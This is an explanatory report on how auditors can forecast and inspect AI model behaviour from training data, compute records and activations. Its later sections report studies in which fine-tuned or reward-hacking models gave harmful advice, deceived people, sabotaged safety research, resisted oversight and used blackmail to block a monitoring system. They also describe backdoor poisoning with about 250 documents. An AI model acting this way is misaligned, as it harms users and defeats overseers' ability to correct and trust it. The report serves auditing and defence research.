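Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Lourie and colleagues reused existing data from two projects, and they accept that better methods may overcome some of these problems.

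Some forecasts have since come close to the actual results. For each of 17 tasks, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted one curve to predict the probability of the right answer from computing power and another to predict accuracy from that probability. For a model left out of the fitting, the combined forecast was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. Li and Liu used records of small models to forecast the average score on ten tests of larger models, which had up to a billion weights. Their average error was 1.6 percentage points. However, the smaller models had already been trained on every data mix in that experiment, so it did not test whether the method could forecast the effect of new data.

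Intermediate checkpoints also help predict a model's later performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted a curve to early checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights and extended it to about four times the computing power. The curve tracked substitute measures that change more smoothly than accuracy. The same approach worked during post-training, but only up to about twice the computing power.

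Keeping the training data fixed makes forecasts more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. If this holds, an auditor could apply test results from one model to another trained on the same text, but not to a model whose developer had changed the text. *Small-Scale Experiments* also gives auditors a reason to question a developer's scaling law. The researchers could not find a reliable law with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one.

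These studies mostly concern pre-training, but the models people use have also been post-trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 versions of models, most of them post-trained. For each amount of pre-training computing power, they estimated a score that 98 per cent of models would not exceed. When they fitted these ceilings to older models and tested them on newer ones, the share of newer models that stayed within them was within 2 percentage points of 98 per cent on four of six tests. On hard mathematics problems, the ceiling kept rising, so an estimate from older models would have been too low for newer ones.

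On tests of knowledge, models before post-training already came close to the best scores developers have achieved with the same computing power, but they fell well short of the best scores on mathematics and following instructions. An auditor with only the pre-training record can therefore say more about what a model is likely to know than about how well it will reason. Even on knowledge, a particular model may fall far short of the best score for its computing power.

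### Computing power as a legal proxy for risk

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the closest supervision. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication). A common estimate of the total for pre-training is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, this comes to about 5.9 × 10^23, or a seventeenth of the threshold.

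A developer can estimate the computing power used in training before training starts, when there is no model to test. An auditor can check the estimate against a supplier's bills, and a model cannot lower it by sandbagging on a test. Zhang and colleagues also found that the ceilings on test scores rise with computing power. When they checked ceilings against newer models, the average error was 2.2 percentage points for a ceiling that varied with computing power and 3.6 for one that ignored it. Knowing the computing power therefore improved these forecasts, but not dramatically.

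The Act treats the figure as an approximation. Its introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold should change as technology does. Annex XIII lists other criteria the Commission must consider when designating a model as posing systemic risk, such as the number of weights, the quality or size of the data, and whether the model handles images as well as text. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may also contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

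Critics argue that several developments have weakened the link between computing power and ability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning. Chinchilla, an early example of more efficient training, did better than Gopher with about the same computing power. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which takes far less computing power than training the large one did. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by also counting the computing power used for the large model when deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model.

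The Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards the total. But the gap that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics suggests that an operation used in post-training may improve some abilities more than one used in pre-training. The total also excludes computing done after release, although the same weights may solve harder problems if the model writes out long reasoning or tries several answers before choosing one.

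According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that alters someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

### Removing hazardous biology from the training data

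The most direct way to learn what a set of documents contributes to a model is to train one model with them and another without. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more scientific and instructional text. When they removed documents, they repeated some of the remaining ones so that every model received the same amount of training.

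The filter used a list of specialist terms that another language model had extracted from scientific papers on hazardous topics. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which caught about 8 per cent of documents, many of them harmless. Some versions then used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones. The strong filter discarded every flagged document in both stages of training, while the weak filter used the classifier in the final stage. Building and running the filters took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

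The researchers measured knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and ran a second version in which the model scored each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

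| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on the biology tests, so the filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better on the second version. Their general knowledge suffered little. Because the models otherwise had the same design and amount of training, this is strong evidence that the removed documents were the source of the biology knowledge. A scaling law based on N and D would predict the same loss for all three models, and a threshold based on computing power would put them in the same category.

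O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The models resisted relearning this material much better than models protected only by post-training. Circuit breaking, a post-training protection that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous subjects, quickly stopped working even under harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles. Each of these fine-tuning runs used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, so it would fall far below the EU's one-third threshold.

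Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information given in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models performed well when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer. In ordinary use, a search tool could supply such an abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

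Other results would have been harder for an auditor to predict from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to weaken the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The experiment covers one subject and relatively small models, none of them instruction-tuned, and multiple-choice questions only indirectly measure the ability to help make a weapon. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this difference arises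 because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

When a developer reports filtering its training data, an auditor can't assume that the filter worked. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that one form of filtering was ineffective for the open-weight model gpt-oss. Model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to explain why filtering works in some cases and not others. An auditor would need the filter's code, a sample of what it kept and discarded, and test results from the finished model.

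### Tracing an answer back to training examples

Retraining a large model without each suspicious document would be far too expensive. Influence functions are a way to estimate the result without retraining. They start from an answer that the model has given and estimate how much more or less likely that answer would have been if a particular training example had counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ

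Here f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f is how much it would change if each weight rose slightly. ℓ is the loss on the training example, and ∇ℓ is the same measure for that loss. H describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying −∇ℓ by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would shift if the example counted for more in training, taking into account the effect of all the other examples. Combining that shift with ∇f gives the estimated effect on the answer. A positive result means the example made the answer more likely.

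H has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the influential examples were more abstractly related to the answer, and examples in one language could influence answers in another. But an example's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer.

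An auditor should not treat these estimates as proof of cause. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating H and partly to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached the settled state that the method assumes. Their third reason is that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour, a problem that a better approximation of H would not fix.

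The method also works backwards from behaviour that someone has already seen. An auditor could use it after finding a worrying answer to choose which of a billion documents to read, then test their influence by retraining a small model without them. The method would be much less useful to an auditor who did not know what answer to look for.

### Forecasting a change of character

Persona vectors offer a way to make a forecast before fine-tuning begins. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can compute one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

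v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations point along v.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same measurement to training data. They ran each proposed training answer through the model and measured how far the activations pointed along v. They then subtracted the measurement for the model's own answer to the same prompt before this training, and averaged the differences over the dataset. If the training answers flatter users more than the model's own answers do, the average is positive, which predicts that training will make the model more flattering. An average near zero predicts little change.

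Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between changes in character after fine-tuning and shifts along the corresponding vectors. This supports using the method to rank datasets for closer inspection. However, an auditor cannot tell from a correlation how often the forecast would be wrong for a new dataset. The auditor also has to decide in advance which traits to measure. An average over a large dataset can hide a few harmful examples, including any that someone planted on purpose.

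The method needs the model's activations as well as the training data, so an auditor who has only documents cannot use it. An auditor may be able to start with checkpoints from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that vectors computed early in pre-training can still steer the model after post-training. It concludes that post-training mainly changes how strongly a trait appears, and that most of the suppression happens during direct preference optimisation. However, steering shows only that a model can express a trait when someone pushes its activations in that direction, not how often it will express the trait in ordinary use.

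### What an auditor could say from the record alone

An auditor with the full training record of the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* could tell, without running the model, that training took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold. With results from similar models, the auditor could forecast its loss and a likely ceiling for its scores on familiar tests. The auditor could also say that the model probably knows much less hazardous biology than one trained on the unfiltered text. A direct comparison between models would support this last claim, provided the auditor had checked what the filter let through.

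The auditor would have much less basis for predicting how the model tends to behave. For example, an auditor who read the preference data for Parikh's models would not have predicted the change in their brand recommendations. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers still lack a practical theory for predicting how abilities emerge from training data.

The record would still help the auditor decide what to test. For example, extra virology papers in the final stage of training would be a reason to test the model's knowledge of viruses. But the auditor could not conclude that the model is safe just because its training data was filtered. Even if the auditor correctly described what the model knows about hazardous biology, that would be a poor guide to what it could help with once a company connected it to a search engine.

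## Which risks can an inspection of the training data miss?

An auditor who has every text used in training, and has confirmed that none is missing, could still misjudge the model. Fine-tuning on bad examples in one subject can change how a model behaves in others. Text written by another model can pass on that model's traits without mentioning them. A few hundred harmful documents are easy to overlook among a hundred million. Reinforcement learning also shapes a model through tasks and scoring rules, which a list of texts may not include.

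### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. This behavior went far beyond anything in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaving against the developers' intentions.

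The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had picked those questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

In two control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the requests gave a legitimate purpose for the code, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) confirms in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in the two insecure datasets are identical, so an auditor who read only the answers could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one. An auditor who also read the requests would notice the flaws, but would probably conclude only that the model might write insecure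 code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for an auditor to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

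The same dataset can also have different effects on different models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in only one. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3 per cent of its default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the training task. An auditor would therefore need the training settings as well as the data, and might still be unable to predict which run would produce a misaligned model.

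Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. In one run, a model had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any misalignment. But their finding that only very large models are consistently affected seems specific to insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with between 7 and 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent when the same models were fine-tuned on good advice.

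The measured rates depend on details of the data and the tests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with bad financial advice and then seemed to reverse it with about 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid reversal largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. This study still supports the effect itself, because models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none of it.

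Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villains because imitating them makes such answers more likely. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Giordani argues instead that the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. In his tests, a misaligned model and the base model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the properly post-trained model assigned it a much lower probability.

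One experiment suggests that erosion isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. A later OpenAI paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, supports a mixture of the two accounts. It reports that some other activation patterns weaken during the harmful fine-tuning, and that restoring them can realign the model. Without an agreed explanation, auditors have no general rule for deciding which datasets are dangerous.

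### Screening the data and tracing the problem back

An auditor could have a program read the whole dataset and flag bad examples. In the cases above, the program would easily find the bad examples if it could recognise them, because there were so many. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code was bad. If a quarter of a dataset is bad, a random sample of 20 examples will contain at least one bad example more than 99 per cent of the time.

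Harmful training data can be hard to recognize. The harmful advice that Vetter and colleagues used had already passed automated screening. Its makers had removed every answer that was openly harmful or that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, but the remaining answers still made all four models misaligned. Some datasets may contain nothing for a program to flag. Domingues and colleagues list studies in which emergent misalignment resulted from training on aesthetic preferences, crude but harmless answers, or individually innocent facts that together suggested a particular person.

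Clean pre-training data does not prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of models pre-trained on four different datasets. All four showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been the least misaligned beforehand.

Examining the data together with the model gives earlier warnings. The toxic persona pattern became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on tests of misalignment. Persona vectors use a similar idea and can estimate, before fine-tuning, how a dataset will shift a chosen trait. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. But to use either method, an auditor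 has to choose the trait or the test questions in advance.

Once a problem has appeared, an auditor can try to trace it to its source. Influence functions are one method. Vetter and colleagues tried another, identifying activation patterns that were stronger in misaligned models than in models fine-tuned on good advice. Strengthening one of these patterns in a well-behaved model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning had produced. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated such patterns most, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency".

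Fine-tuning on the documents that Vetter and colleagues found did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Their search therefore found related text but did not show that it caused the behaviour. They searched a public collection because the models' developers had not disclosed the real pre-training data. An auditor with full disclosure could search the real data, but would still need a similar experiment to confirm the cause.

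### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that the student can pick up the teacher's traits from text that has no apparent connection with those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although an auditor who read all of its fine-tuning data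 would have seen only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between models with the same starting weights but not between models trained independently. According to their theoretical explanation, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), training a student to imitate the teacher's output will, under suitable conditions, change the student's weights in the same general direction as the teacher's weights changed when it acquired the trait.

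A simplified version of the argument needs only a few lines. Let *d* be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and suppose that the student still has the original weights. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the square of that difference, its weights change by

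*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J**d*,

where *η* is the learning rate. Multiplying the two changes together, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether they point the same way:

*d* · *s* = *η* ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This explains how training on lists of numbers can give a student its teacher's fondness for cats. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer *Jd*, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with shared starting weights, the argument covers only one small step and cannot be used to predict how much of the trait the student will acquire.

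Later experiments conflict on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with an add-on of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found subliminal learning only with add-ons like these. It proposes that the student learns to add a fixed direction to its activations, much like a persona vector.

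*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the opposite on several points. In its experiments, traits passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, and without add-ons. Those experiments used base models, and at least some trained the student on the teacher's word probabilities, which carry more information than a list of numbers. These differences may explain part of the disagreement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between copies of the same model, but cites a study that found it between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the risk just because the teacher and student are different models, but has most reason to worry when they are closely related.

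Reading the text more carefully is unlikely to help. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), traits can survive faithful paraphrasing and can even pass through text that contradicts them. The paper also cites work that extends hidden transfer to preference data. This makes it more plausible, but does not confirm, that the models judging the answers had passed on their own preferences, as Parikh suspected in the case of brand recommendations.

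Comparing the text with the predictions of the models involved is more promising. Nief and colleagues describe a study that found the signal at the points in the text where teacher and student would have predicted different words. Excluding those points from training eliminated the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that can identify a transferred trait even when nobody knows what to look for. The paper tests the method on one model with 7 billion weights and assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. It does not explore traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

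A disclosure should therefore identify any models that generated training text and include their system prompts. An auditor who knew that a teacher model had been instructed to love cats would know to test the student model's opinions of animals.

### A few harmful documents among millions

Much of the training text comes from websites that outsiders can edit, so it may also contain harmful documents that someone placed there deliberately. Researchers call this data poisoning. An attacker might use it to implant a backdoor.

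Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to each model's training data to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

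The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

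An auditor who reads a random sample could easily miss so few documents. If *m* of the *N* documents in a dataset are harmful and the auditor reads *k* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful document is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*.

If 250 of 100 million documents are harmful, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 1 million has about a 92 per cent chance. One person working full-time, at one minute per document, would need about eight years to read the larger sample. It would contain two or three harmful documents on average, and the reader would have to recognise at least one. The table shows how the chance of success falls when the reader recognises only some of the harmful documents.

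| Documents read, out of 100 million | Reader recognises every harmful document | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 million | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 10 million | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% |

These figures assume that a reader has an independent chance of noticing each harmful document. But documents from one attacker may resemble each other, and a reader who misses one will probably miss the rest.

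A program could scan all 100 million documents, which would remove the sampling problem but produce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless documents, someone would have to check about 100,000 documents to find at most 250 harmful ones. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* showed that screening an entire training set is practical. But O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject to remove, whereas an auditor looking for a backdoor may not know the trigger or the behaviour. Souly and colleagues recommend research on filtering but did not test any filters. They also mention a study in which a model learned an attacker's chosen response to a prompt although that prompt and response never appeared in the training data, so even a perfect search for suspicious phrases could fail.

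Tracing a backdoor to its source is also difficult, because the auditor first needs to see the bad behaviour. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include it. An auditor could instead search the weights for signs of a backdoor, but that method has its own limits.

It is unclear how serious the threat is for the models people use. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and more complex behaviours may require more poisoned documents. In their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors implanted during pre-training survive realistic safety training, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive.

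### Training on flawed tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so even a perfect reading of the training text would miss much of what happens. An environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores it. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to score well without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini on questions in four subjects, using one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became broadly misaligned, but an auditor who saw only the questions could not have told which grader the developer had used.

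MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour even when no grader is designed to reward bad answers. They trained models on programming tasks whose tests the models could cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims.

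Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and told it of ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to passing programming tests. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that monitored it. In another, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules to increase its own influence. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to.

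A short instruction in the system prompt changed this result. When told that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. An auditor who had the tasks, tests and scores but not the system prompt would therefore lack important information. The instruction may not always work, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from it.

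They also tried giving the model the same message through its training text. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, but after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. An auditor who read those documents, or asked the model for its opinions, would probably have predicted that it would become less misaligned than the others.

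The damage can be narrower. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people more often, invented more facts and interfered more with attempts to oversee it. An auditor who relied on the main test would have missed these changes.

Auditors could try to close this gap by inspecting the training environments as well as the text. Jose and Stastny offer some support for this, because models trained on a version of their environment with the known flaws fixed were less misaligned than those that had learned to cheat. But they had designed the environment so that models could cheat and knew where its flaws were, so their experiment does not show that an auditor could find flaws in an unfamiliar one.

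Records of the model's answers during training may be easier to use than the environment's code. In the Jose and Stastny experiment, cheating was so common that an auditor who read a few answers from late in training would almost certainly have seen it. Harmful documents in pre-training data can be far rarer. The auditor would still have to recognise the cheating, which is easy when a program quits before its tests run but harder when the task is to write a persuasive report or carry out research. Wang and colleagues warn that some reward hacking may become undetectable as models become more capable than the people who supervise them.

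## What do a model's weights and internal activity reveal?

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the training record can still examine the finished model. Most methods for doing this analyze the model's activations, which change with every input, rather than its weights, which stay fixed. For each word or part of a word in a text, every layer of the model passes an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers, to the next layer. These vectors can contain information that never appears in the model's answer.

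### Probes

A probe reads one property from these vectors. To build a probe that detects lies, an auditor starts with a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's replies, each labelled as honest or a lie. The auditor runs every reply through the model again, records the vectors at one layer and averages them over the words of the reply. A linear probe turns this average, *h*, into a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

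A fitting program adjusts the constant *b* and *w*, a list of numbers as long as *h*, until lies score high and honest replies score low. The auditor then tests the probe on replies the program did not use, and uses AUROC to measure how well it separates lies from honest replies.

Labels can be harder to get than activations, because a false answer is a lie only if the model could have given the true one. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) train probes on transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection that addresses this difficulty. In the setting they use for training, a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Nobody can build such a probe for an unanticipated problem, because there are no examples to label.

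A probe with a high score may also have learned the wrong thing. If every lie in the training examples followed an instruction to lie, the probe may be detecting traces of the instruction instead of the lie. It would still do well on new examples of the same kind, but it could miss a lie that the model told without being instructed to.

### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor has to choose a probe's question in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of things that a model seems to represent, and the auditor can look through it for anything worrying. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few patterns out of a very large stock:

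*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. "Sparse" means nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one vector. A researcher reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a name, such as "flattery" or "medical advice".

The auditor needs activations from a large body of text, and a lot of time. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute, note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that sparse autoencoders find millions of features and that interpretability methods produce more output than anyone can read. They suggest having AI agents do the repetitive inspection.

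The names given to features are guesses, and a feature named "flattery" may respond to something else that the flattering passages had in common. Auditors can test a name by strengthening the feature and watching what the model does, much as Wang and colleagues strengthened the "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call it a hypothesis that features are easier to interpret than a model's individual units. The sum also only approximates the vector, so a model may contain a piece of information even if no feature corresponds to it.

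### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to ask questions about a model's activation vectors in ordinary language. They made an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model under examination with a small add-on trained on about a million examples to answer such questions. In some examples, the oracle received vectors from a conversation and had to answer a question about the system prompt. In others, it had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review was positive, or give the words that came just before or after the recorded vectors.

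To question the oracle, an auditor records vectors from the suspect model and writes a prompt with a placeholder for each one, followed by the question. At each placeholder, the program adds the recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activation vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. This keeps the direction of *v* but rescales it to a size that the oracle can handle. Training an oracle took 10 hours on one specialised chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. The auditor needs the model's weights, because the oracle starts as a copy of them.

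Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with a secret. One group of models played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method, even though its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. On another model, which followed hidden instructions in its prompt, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a simple black-box method, which had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

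Wrong answers are common and look just like right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles, which named the secret word in 17 to 65 per cent of trials. They also asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle rated its confidence at 100 both when it gave the right word and when it gave a wrong one. Across all its answers, that oracle's average confidence rating was higher when it was wrong.

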